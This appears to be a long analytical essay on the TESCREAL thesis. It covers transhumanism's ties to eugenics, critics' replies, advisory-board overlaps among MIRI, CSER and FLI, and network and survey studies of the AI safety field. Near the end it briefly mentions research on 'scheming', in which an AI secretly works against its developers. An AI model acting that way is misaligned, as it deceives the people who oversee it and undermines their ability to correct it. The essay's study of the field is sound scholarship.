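The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which people choose improvements for themselves or their families, whereas in the first wave governments decided who was fit to have children. They see the same aim in both, a superior kind of human being. Defenders of enhancement usually reply that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. Their opponents doubt that the choice would stay free once most parents had chosen enhancement and the rest were afraid their children would be left behind.

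Gebru and Torres cite racist messages from 1996 in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote one of them. He apologised for it and repudiated it in 2023, but Torres complains that he did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom also listed "dysgenic pressures" among existential risks, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. He added that IQ scores had been rising and that the process would be too slow to matter. A former member of the effective altruism movement reported that its leaders had tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

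Bostrom's message is direct evidence of what an influential member of the network once wrote, while Huxley's presidency mainly shows where a word came from. None of these examples involves Russell, Rees, Price or Hawking.

### From a shared vision to the race for AGI

Gebru and Torres argue that a shared vision of the future connects this history to present-day companies. The movements look forward to abundance, very long lives and a posthuman civilisation among the stars, and AGI seems the quickest way to get there. Believers therefore founded, funded or joined companies that try to build it. Other believers came to fear that AGI would destroy this future, so they took up AI safety. On this account, those who want to speed up AGI development share an ideological origin with those who want to stop it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's judgement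 that the visions of effective altruists and "effective accelerationists" are "more or less identical".

Torres finds the vision dangerous because of longtermist arithmetic. Bostrom suggested that the future might hold 10⁵² digital lives. Even a 1% chance that he is right gives an expected number of 10⁵⁰. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10³⁰ lives, over a hundred billion billion times the number of people now alive. Torres fears that someone who took this seriously could justify almost any harm to people living today.

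Thiel's and Tallinn's early investments in DeepMind support part of the account. But a business doesn't need an ideology to want a machine that could do most paid work, and Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are after profit. It is very hard to say how much less the two companies would have spent on AI if nobody had hoped to colonise galaxies.

AGI may not be a single goal. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found that definitions of AGI rest on a wide range of incompatible values, so two companies could both say they were pursuing it and want quite different things.

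The paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on history, including Huxley's connection to eugenics, so a critic who discredits the acronym still has to answer it. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Gebru and Torres say that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. For example, engineers can check a program that reads chest X-rays against thousands of X-rays, but nobody can list every task for a machine that is supposed to do anything.

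### Several kinds of transhumanism

Historians of transhumanism describe a more divided movement. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writing since the 1960s about cryonics (freezing the dead), nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three pictures of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. All three seem to predict a grand, even cosmic, fulfilment of human destiny, but they involve different liberal ideas of who or what makes history happen. Transhumanists who agreed that posthumans were coming could therefore disagree about whether anybody should be in charge of the transition.

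Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, take the history back to the First World War and again find several ideological configurations, with different political values.

Campos and Schiff come closer to describing a single culture. They describe transhumanism as its first major component, with close ties to both MIRI and FHI. In the late 2000s and early 2010s, much of this culture turned into rationalism under Yudkowsky's influence. Effective altruism then became steadily more important. The rationalists prized uncomfortable truths, high standards of debate, and the use of calculation to settle both factual and moral questions. Campos and Schiff think this partly explains the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

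People who argue in the same way can reach different conclusions. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and people within this culture still disagree about whether that was a disaster. Some say the grant sped up dangerous technology. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. Both sides ask what would have happened without the grant, a typical effective altruist question, and reach opposite answers. According to Campos and Schiff, the people in charge also changed. In 2015 and 2016, people who thought AI safety was less intractable and expected slower progress began to take over from MIRI's circle.

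Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the fear of powerful machines to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, as well as to transhumanism. In 1960, 28 years before the extropians published their first magazine, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. A computer scientist could therefore have learned the fear from Wiener without ever meeting a transhumanist.

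### Guilt by association and the genetic fallacy

In June 2023, ten months before First Monday published the paper, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered the thesis in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *TESCREAL*, they called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory whose proponents group different philosophies together without understanding that some of the philosophies' tenets are incompatible.

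Some of the tenets conflict. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on Goertzel's website, describes More's philosophy as a mixture of Nietzsche and the anti-government individualism of the novelist Ayn Rand. Rand thought altruism was a vice, which is hard to reconcile with effective altruism. The extropians also wanted governments to leave technology alone, while Yudkowsky now wants them to ban superintelligence by treaty. Torres could answer that the bundle developed over time, so its later members needn't believe everything the earlier ones did. That is a reasonable description of a tradition, but it makes the acronym a poor guide to any one person's beliefs.

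Inferring people's beliefs from the company they keep is guilt by association, although company is sometimes good evidence. Anyone who founds a transhumanist association, for example, is probably a transhumanist. An advisory role is much weaker evidence, because the adviser may have agreed to be listed and never come to a meeting. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. The New Zealand writer Danyl McLauchlan made a similar point about effective altruists, who mostly want to help the poor and were astonished to be accused of belonging to a eugenics conspiracy.

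Rejecting an idea because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Early chemists learned a lot from alchemists, but that doesn't make chemistry any less true. Likewise, Huxley's career cannot show whether a machine with a badly chosen objective would be dangerous. But origins can suggest where to look for prejudice, and Gebru and Torres claim that discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. The movement's ancestry isn't enough to show that, so they need evidence about people working on AGI now.

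Both sides can commit the fallacy. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own talk of secular religion to theological arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if that history is right, it has no bearing on whether the critics are wrong.

### What Brennan concedes

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a June 2024 article for Asterisk, Brennan concedes more to Torres than the other critics do. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan observes that they can only have this argument because both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do a lot to determine it. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice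 that both believed in elections.

Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments about AI risk and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Similarly, "liberal democracy" is a good name for what the two main American parties share, but nobody could use it to predict how a person votes.

Brennan also denies that longtermists act on Bostrom's arithmetic. People who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, so they don't need to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous population. Philosophers in the movement mostly treat such calculations as paradoxes to escape from. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is factual. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever they think of people in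 the distant future.

The reply is strong on individual beliefs but less convincing at the end, where Brennan attributes Torres's whole critique to a rejection of technological progress. Torres did argue for slowing or halting innovation. But Gebru also wrote the thesis, and someone who likes technology could accept most of it.

### Scholarship in 2025

Recent critics have tended to claim less than Gebru and Torres. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) examines experts who think AGI is coming soon. It acknowledges that they argue openly about when and how AGI will arrive and whether it will be a blessing, but finds that they share assumptions about technology and history, many of which it traces to singularitarianism. Brennan concedes something similar, and the evidence supports shared assumptions better than it supports a single ideology.

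*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) argues that longtermism can lead people to criticise AI because of existential risk, or to treat AGI as necessary for humanity's long-term future. Knowing that somebody is a longtermist therefore doesn't show which of these views they hold.

Other work still groups very different people together. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) classes Bostrom, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton as "cyberlibertarians" who warn that AGI threatens humanity's survival. Kurzweil hardly belongs in that group, since he had publicly told people not to fear AI. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025) places techno-utopian and early transhumanist thought on an "up wing", opposite a "down wing" concerned with environmental justice. Its author openly sides with the down wing.

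Hughes and Sennesh discussed the acronym again that November in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They were also there to discuss the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it, so their objection is not simply a defence of Silicon Valley.

### The authors' own ties

Hardly anyone in the dispute is an outsider. Torres worked as a research assistant to Kurzweil and wrote for FLI. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls giving talks at FHI, publishing dozens of articles in defence of longtermism and being a "true believer" until about 2019. Torres had already changed their mind once by then, telling Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that one of their first papers had attacked transhumanism. Torres knows the network from the inside, but may judge it more harshly for having left. Gebru's institute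 concentrates on harm that AI already does, and competes with the AI risk organisations for attention.

The critics have ties too. Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom, and Asterisk is close to effective altruism. Campos founded an organisation that works on AI risk. According to the author note in Bell and Taillandier, Taillandier had a post at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose first academic director was Price. These ties are good reasons to check each author's claims, but dismissing an argument because of them would be the genetic fallacy again.

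### Four things the networks might have shared

"One ideology" can mean a common origin, membership, belief or purpose. Institutes have a common origin if their founders or ideas came from the same earlier movement, and common membership if the same people belong to them. They have a common belief if their members accept the same claims, and a common purpose if their members are trying to bring about the same thing. People can share some of these without sharing the others. Yudkowsky and Goertzel, for example, had shared an institute and many futurist hopes, but by 2010 each thought the other's plan for AI was a serious mistake.

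Several early advisers fit the thesis well. De Grey advised the cryonics company Alcor, and Torres reports that Bostrom is one of its customers. Goertzel wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Musk, who advised CSER and FLI, later started Neuralink to connect brains to computers. In 2022 he called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his philosophy, but that was eight years after he joined CSER's list, so the remark isn't evidence of what he believed when he joined.

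Russell came from academic AI, Rees and Hawking from cosmology, and Price from philosophy. Their arguments about AI risk did not depend on transhumanism. Russell's warning about badly chosen objectives, for example, does not assume that people want to extend their lives.

Hawking and Rees shared some ideas with the movements. Hawking often urged people to settle other planets, and Rees has written about posthumans spreading beyond the Earth. But Rees did not share the transhumanist enthusiasm for cryonics, and has recalled telling its supporters that he would rather end up in an English churchyard than a Californian refrigerator.

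The table shows how well the evidence supports each kind of link between the institutes and the older futurist movements.

| Institute | Origin | Membership | Belief | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute / MIRI | Strong | Strong | Fairly strong in the early years | Strong at first, then reversed |
| FHI | Strong | Strong among its leading figures | Partial | Partial |
| CSER | Partial | Slight | Weak | Weak |
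| FLI | Partial | Moderate | Weak among the advisers | Weak |

The Singularity Institute is the clearest case, because Yudkowsky came to it from the extropian list and its executive director still held some transhumanist views in 2012. But its purpose has changed from trying to build a superintelligence to asking governments to prevent one.

At FHI, Bostrom and Sandberg came from the extropian circle and began by working on human enhancement. But Oxford's appointment panels limited Bostrom's ability to hire people who thought as he did, and even Drexler, another veteran of the futurist movements, disagreed with him about AI.

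CSER fits poorly with the claim that the networks shared one ideology. Tallinn brought his worry about AI to the centre from Yudkowsky's circle, but the other founders, Price and Rees, came from elsewhere. Of the first 23 advisers, apparently only Bostrom had founded a transhumanist organisation. The centre's work on bird flu and climate change also makes sense to people with no interest in a posthuman future.

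FLI had closer ties, through Tallinn, Musk and Bostrom, whom Torres places on its original scientific advisory board. But both supporters and opponents of transhumanism could have agreed with its mild 2015 letter, and its first grants went to teams with opposing methods. Alda's and Freeman's advisory roles do not show whether either had any opinion about longtermism.

### How to settle the question

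A historian could test the claim that the advisers shared the same beliefs by collecting dated statements from every adviser, ideally from before they joined. Readers who didn't know which institute each person advised would then code the statements on separate questions: whether the person favours human enhancement, expects AGI this century, thinks the distant future outweighs the present, and wants anyone to build AGI at all. If an adviser said nothing on a question, the readers should record the answer as unknown.

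If the ideas form a bundle, an adviser's answer to one question should predict the answers to the others. Suppose half of CSER's 23 advisers favoured enhancement and half were longtermists. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about six people would hold both, but if they nearly always went together, about eleven would. With so few people, an overlap of seven or eight could easily be due to chance. The historian would also need a comparison group of similar scientists who never joined a board, because some of these beliefs may be common among physicists or AI researchers.

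Counting words would not settle the question, because counts show which works mention a movement but not which ones support it. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) searched a collection of writing on the moral status of machines and found "transhumanism" in 15 works (5.6%) and "effective altruism" in seven (2.6%). Gebru and Torres's own paper would score very highly for all seven movements, although it criticises them.

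Purpose would be harder to establish, because almost every institute says it wants to benefit humanity. The best evidence would be private minutes and emails about what each institute refused to study or fund. For example, if CSER's founders had turned down work on pandemics because it did nothing for a posthuman future, that would be much stronger evidence of their purpose than the names on CSER's website.

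## What studies of the networks have measured

Researchers have measured features of the networks such as who held posts at several organisations, who wrote papers together and who cited the same works, but nobody has coded the early advisers' beliefs in the way described above. Most of these studies cover the field after 2015, when it was much larger. Counting shared board members, one of the older methods, requires only dated lists of names, so it also works for the early boards.

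### Counting shared advisers

An interlock is a tie between two organisations that have a board member in common. Sociologists first studied interlocks between companies, partly to learn whether banks controlled other firms and how information travelled between boardrooms. Political scientists later applied the method to think tanks. Among 277 policy research organisations in Washington between 2008 and 2015, only about one pair in 200 shared a director. Those ties were more clearly related to money and subject matter than to ideology, so a shared director is weak evidence that two organisations hold the same beliefs.

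The same count for the AI risk institutes starts with a matrix, B, with a row for each person and a column for each institute. An entry is 1 if the person advised the institute and 0 if not. The version below uses the best-known advisers of early 2015 and puts people with identical entries on one line. It leaves out founders, staff and anyone whose role is unclear.

| Advisers | MIRI | CSER | FLI |
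|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bostrom, Tegmark | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hawking, Musk, Church | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singer, Shanahan, Boden | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rossi, Brynjolfsson, Wilczek, Alda, Freeman | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find how many advisers CSER and FLI shared, multiply each person's two entries and add up the results. Russell contributes 1 × 1 = 1, and Hawking, Musk and Church contribute 1 each. Everyone else has a 0 in at least one of the two columns and adds nothing, so the total is 4. Doing this for every pair of columns gives the matrix product BᵀB:

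| | MIRI | CSER | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| CSER | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| FLI | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Each number on the diagonal is the size of a board, and each of the others is the number of advisers two boards shared. All three of MIRI's advisers also advised CSER, but only Russell advised both MIRI and FLI.

Large boards have more chances to share members than small ones, so overlaps are easier to compare as a percentage of the distinct people on the two boards. CSER and FLI each had nine advisers and had four in common, or 29% of their 14 distinct advisers. MIRI and CSER shared 3 of 9, or 33%, and MIRI and FLI shared 1 of 11, or 9%.

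### How the choice of names changes the answer

These percentages look precise, but they depend heavily on whom one counts:

| People counted | MIRI and CSER | MIRI and FLI | CSER and FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known advisers | 3 of 9 (33%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| The same, plus well-known founders | 3 of 13 (23%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| The same, plus people with unclear roles | 4 of 13 (31%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
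| Advisers only, with CSER's full list | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

Counting founders raises the share of people that CSER and FLI have in common, because Tallinn helped to found both and Tegmark co-founded FLI and advised CSER. It lowers the share for MIRI and CSER, because none of their founders clearly held a role at the other institute. If unclear roles are also counted, nearly half the people at CSER and FLI had a tie to both.

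Using CSER's full list makes the biggest difference, reducing the overlap with FLI from 29% to 13%. The full list has 26 names, assuming nobody had left by 2015, because Russell, Singer and Musk joined the original 23. Famous people are the most likely to receive several invitations, so a network drawn from the famous names alone would more than double the apparent overlap between the two boards.

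Adding the Lifeboat Foundation shows a weakness in the measure. Lifeboat had 1,500 advisers in 2011. Even if these had included all 26 of CSER's advisers, the overlap would have been 26 out of 1,500, or 1.7%. Dividing by the size of the smaller board instead would give 100%. Neither figure would be much use, because being on a list with 1,500 people is little evidence of knowing them.

Some overlap could also happen by chance. If two institutes choose *a* and *b* advisers at random from the same *N* people, they will share *ab*/*N* on average. CSER's 26 advisers and FLI's nine would share four on average only if *N* were about 58. Both institutes could surely have approached more people than that. Friendship is a better explanation than chance, since Tegmark was already on CSER's list with Hawking and Church when he assembled FLI's board. But we cannot tell from the count whether he chose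 them because he knew them or because they agreed with him, or whether any of them passed an idea from one institute to the other.

### Databases and maps

Rice's database, AI Watch, covers far more people. By June 2024 it listed 9,061 positions at 155 organisations. It combines different roles and years, so Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark and Tallinn each appear under MIRI, CSER and FLI, although only Russell clearly advised all three in early 2015.

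Rice warns that most of the entries still need sorting. About 90% do not specify how the position relates to AI safety. About two-thirds have no end date, which may mean that the person is still there or that nobody has checked. OpenAI has the longest list, with 363 people, so a count of ties across the whole database would mostly reflect ties among employees. AI Watch is a good source of names for a historian to check, but a poor record of any particular year.

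Maps of the field have mostly relied on their makers' judgement. In *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources*, Turchin names three earlier attempts, from 2012–13, 2014 and 2015. He praises the 2015 one, by Andrew Critch, as the most useful, but complains that it ignored organisations with a different view of global risks. An outsider relying on Critch's map could have wrongly concluded that everyone in the field thought alike.

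Turchin tried to include every active organisation that wanted to prevent global catastrophes. He had the impression that the small ones sought out MIRI and FHI and ignored one another, perhaps because associating with a larger institute brought more prestige. This would put the two institutes at the centre of the network. But he used only public statements and admitted that he could not show the underlying relationships. He thought AI safety had more cooperation than any other part of the field, and that most of this cooperation was hidden from outsiders.

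Readers of his map sent corrections, many of them for misspellings such as "Circovic" for Ćirković and "Karl" for Carl Shulman. Such mistakes matter more in a network study than on a map, because a computer that treats two spellings as two people will miss every tie that depends on their being the same person.

### What the literature shows

Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, studied publications instead of posts. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents and grouped them by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite many of the same works.

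A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it. A book that 50 documents in the collection cite adds 1/50 to the link between any two of them, while a reference that only two documents cite adds 1/2. This makes sense because half the field might cite Bostrom for a definition without having much else in common.

The team discarded documents with few or no shared references, and then groups that most members judged irrelevant, such as those in which "existential risk" related to illness. This left 1,105 documents in ten groups, including AI, climate change, pandemics, food security and transhumanism. The catalogue had about 10 relevant documents a year around 2010 and more than 150 in 2023.

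Jehn and colleagues note that the transhumanism group does not directly concern the management of catastrophes, and they attribute its presence partly to the early researchers' connections to transhumanism. This is relevant to the dispute over a shared ideology because it supports a common origin for part of the field. It does not show how many of the people who wrote about pandemics or food supplies held transhumanist views. A paper that attacked transhumanism could also cite the same works as one that defended it.

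A few people wrote a large share of the work on the field's foundations and on food security. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger had published the most documents across all the groups. About 75% of all authors were men, and none of the ten most productive was a woman. Women still made up a larger share of authors than of the early advisory boards, where they held about one seat in ten. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications.

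Nuclear war has no separate group, although people have studied it for decades, probably because many of its specialists never use either search phrase. OpenAlex records universities but not the institutes within them, so it cannot separate CSER from the rest of Cambridge. Several members of the team worked at CSER or at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters and helped decide which groups were relevant. The team published its data and code, so others can test those decisions.

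A study of publications can show who produced the field's literature, but it leaves out the people whose job was to get that literature noticed. This is the main problem for a history of advisers. Hawking could lend CSER his name without writing a paper on existential risk, and Alda's and Freeman's work for FLI would not appear in the catalogue at all.

### Two hundred chosen papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, an online post by doctoral students in social science, maps who wrote AI safety papers together between 2015 and 2025. The students chose 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They linked authors who had written a paper together, and institutions whose researchers had done so.

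About 347 of the institutions (95.6%) belong to a single component, meaning a group in which all the institutions are linked by co-authorship, either directly or through other institutions. Only 16 are outside it. Institutions in the same component have not necessarily worked closely together. If a researcher at Oxford wrote a paper with one at Berkeley, who wrote a different paper with somebody at Anthropic, all three institutions are in the same component, even if Oxford and Anthropic never had any contact.

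A few large collaborations can also connect nearly everyone. One paper with authors from ten institutions creates 45 lines. To reduce the weight of lines between people on long papers, the students set each line's weight to 1 divided by the square root of one less than the number of authors. Each pair on a five-author paper gets a weight of 0.5, and each pair on a 17-author paper gets 0.25. But someone on the longer paper has 16 co-authors, so their lines add up to 4, twice the total for someone on the shorter one. The weighting therefore limits the effect of long papers without removing it, and does not change the size of the component.

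The students found an assortativity of 0.087, which means that institutions formed only slightly more ties with their own type, such as universities, companies or non-profits, than they would by chance. Assortativity is 1 if every tie joins two institutions of the same type, and about 0 if partners mix at random. If, for example, chance alone would put 40% of ties between institutions of the same type, a value of 0.087 would raise that by 0.087 × 60%, to about 45%.

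The students compare the field to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent. People who had belonged to more than one institution made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. Most had moved in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but ranked well below elite universities on a measure that gives more credit for ties to well-connected partners.

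The field could have low assortativity by type of employer and still share an outlook. A joint paper by a professor and a company researcher counts as a tie between different types of institution even if the two met in the same reading group and agree about everything.

The choice of papers is a more serious problem. The students wanted the works that practitioners considered canonical, so they began with landmark papers and then found others through social media, two forums and the publications of prominent researchers. They checked the result against four reading lists. Searching under a prominent person's name finds more papers by that person, and a canon leaves out obscure teams that might have formed separate components. The method therefore tends to produce a connected network with famous people at its centre, even if the whole field is more scattered.

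One reader of the post pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, almost as many as the whole collection, and suspected that adding similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Such programmes borrow supervisors from universities, which could make universities look more central than they are. Another reader noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the chosen papers, had about 5,000 citations. The students agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be an important check. They had avoided selecting by keyword because they feared it would distort their picture of a field whose members use different vocabularies.

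### Safety and ethics at the conferences

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers. "Ethics" here means work on problems such as bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use.

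They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If specialists had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 51%, given the size of each group. Measured by the share of collaborations that stayed within the field, safety was only a little more insular than ethics, its critics' field. That share was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety specialist and 68.2% for those involving an ethics specialist.

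The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide, because the calculation appears to leave out authors who had worked on both subjects, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The three percentages are exactly consistent with one another if those authors are excluded.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics specialists. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with very many others, rather than from the divide between the camps. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the figure to zero in both the real and shuffled networks.

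Their evidence on distance is better, though the gap is modest. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics specialist could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The study leaves out journals, company reports and preprints, and it begins in 2020, so it misses much of MIRI's and FHI's work and all of the years when the early boards formed.

### Fieldwork on an "epistemic community"

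Counting papers can show that people work together, but not how newcomers learn what to believe, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues tried to explain in "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024). They argue that several overlapping groups, with ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, have merged into one epistemic community. The term usually means a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and claim authority to advise on it. Ahmed and colleagues' definition requires shared values and ways of producing knowledge, so a student who posts on a forum could belong before being recognised as an expert.

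They looked at four places where the community forms and passes on its ideas:

| Site | What it can do for the community |
|---|---|
| Web forums and career advice | Bring in newcomers and direct them to jobs |
| Forecasting | Turn beliefs about future AI into dates and probabilities |
| Safety research | Turn moral concerns into technical problems |
| Prize competitions | Pay people to work on questions the community has chosen |

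The four sites reinforce one another. The paper opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, discovers the forums, takes a job at a technology company to reduce the danger, and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. None of these steps is sinister, and most academic fields recruit students in a similar way, but Ahmed worries that a single community may have supplied the arguments, the career advice and the money.

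Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. For years she had noticed a tightly clustered community at AI events, and she wanted to see what would happen when it became rich. Some computer science professors accepted his foundation's money to take a term off from teaching and treated it as an ordinary grant. She had also met people who wore effective altruism merchandise and told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

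These examples partly undermine the claim of shared values. A professor who takes a grant without asking about the funder's philosophy, or a member who comes for the companionship, may belong to the network without accepting its beliefs. But the examples also show how the community could gain influence without converting everyone, which is probably the more important part of the argument.

The study describes one community closely, with no comparable account of another. It can show how forums and prizes fit together, but not whether AI safety is more insular than AI ethics or physics. The choice of sites also favours people who use forums, enter competitions or seek career advice, so the study provides little evidence about advisers like Hawking and Rees.

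Ahmed's paper appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's paper on the TESCREAL bundle. The issue's editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. They chose this "supportive" process because earlier reviewers had objected to papers that criticised the AI community or discussed power. Those objections may have been unfair, but critics who review one another have the same problem they find in AI safety. The two papers are therefore not fully independent evidence.

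### What people in the field answer

Members do not seem to have published a detailed reply to Ahmed and colleagues. When somebody posted the paper's introduction on a forum that many members read, the few comments were about its long blocks of text, and one reader had trouble finding the main point. Nobody disputed the claim that members belonged to an epistemic community.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, several people in the field defended insularity as a way to save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said he had to vet strangers but could just message people he knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences took about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI was like three years elsewhere.

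Outsiders had also avoided the early researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics had regarded the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their wariness to the suspicion people feel towards a religious recruiter. If respected journals and departments excluded the early researchers, they had little choice but to talk to one another.

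Krueger was less sympathetic to the excuses he heard later. In 2023 he listed the reasons people outside universities gave for not publishing at the usual conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first reason amounts to insiders describing their own insularity.

Transformer describes some of the resulting problems. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers from AI safety kept rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers compared the study of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, to research on ape language 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' signs. The researchers who made this comparison wanted stricter evidence because they took the danger seriously. Transformer also discloses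 that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024.

One way to measure insularity is to check whether outsiders test the field's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. If a quarter of alignment papers cited an independent check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time. Navaie also did all the coding alone, while proposing a code of conduct that calls for more verification. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

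The field may also have opened up to new kinds of people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a move into technical governance and the safety of whole systems, including the people and organisations around a model, and treats this move as a response to the critics. That is possible, but AI safety also grew enormously in these years, and governments began asking its researchers practical questions. Either change would have brought in new kinds of people even without the critics.

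### Insiders' and outsiders' estimates of the danger

In surveys, people who work on AI risk report more worry than AI researchers in general. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. In late 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The respondents' median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

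Part of the gap may come from the different wording of the two questions, since a future could be drastically worse than it might have been even if nobody died. The surveys are also two years apart, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond in both groups.

Selection could produce a large gap in risk estimates even if everyone answered identical questions. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 AI researchers, 1,000 put the risk at 30% and 9,000 put it at 2%, so the average is 4.8%. If 20% of the worried researchers go into safety work but only 1% of the others do, the safety field has 200 worried members and 90 unworried ones, and their average estimate is about 21%. The gap arises because people chose jobs that fit what they already believed, without anyone learning anything new or giving in to pressure from colleagues.

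This makes the insiders' higher estimates weaker evidence of danger, but it does not make the outsiders right. Researchers who think AI is very dangerous may avoid building it, so selection also lowers the average estimate among those who build it. Insiders have also usually spent longer on the arguments, which should give their estimates some weight. Separating these causes would require surveying the same people before they chose a career and again some years later. If their estimates rose only after they joined the field, that would suggest learning or social pressure, but would not show which.

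Interviews show more about what insiders disagree on. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which the interviewer asked them for their own view of the world rather than one deferring to other people's. They disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. All of them already took the risk at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews could not show disagreement between the field and its sceptics.

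The early advisory boards had a stronger form of the same bias, because the institutes could choose each member. A survey of CSER's advisers in 2015 would therefore have reflected the centre's choice of advisers more than scientific opinion.

### The missing study of the boards

No published study seems to cover the early advisory boards themselves. The overlap calculation above is preliminary because it uses one date and an incomplete list. A proper study would need each person's title and the dates they joined and left. Archived copies of the institutes' websites could supply some of this. American charities must name their directors on annual tax forms, which makes interlock research on think tanks fairly easy, but the forms are much less useful for unpaid advisers. CSER belonged to a British university and did not file them.

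Dated lists would show how the network grew, because two different histories could have produced the same matrix in 2015. Tegmark could have joined CSER's list and then recruited three of its members to FLI, which would mean the ties spread through him. Or all four could have already worked together, in which case the overlap between the boards may only reflect an older friendship.

The study would also need evidence of what each adviser did, such as comments on drafts, introductions to donors and attendance at meetings. Without that evidence, it would count Russell and Freeman equally as members of FLI's advisory board, however much each of them did.

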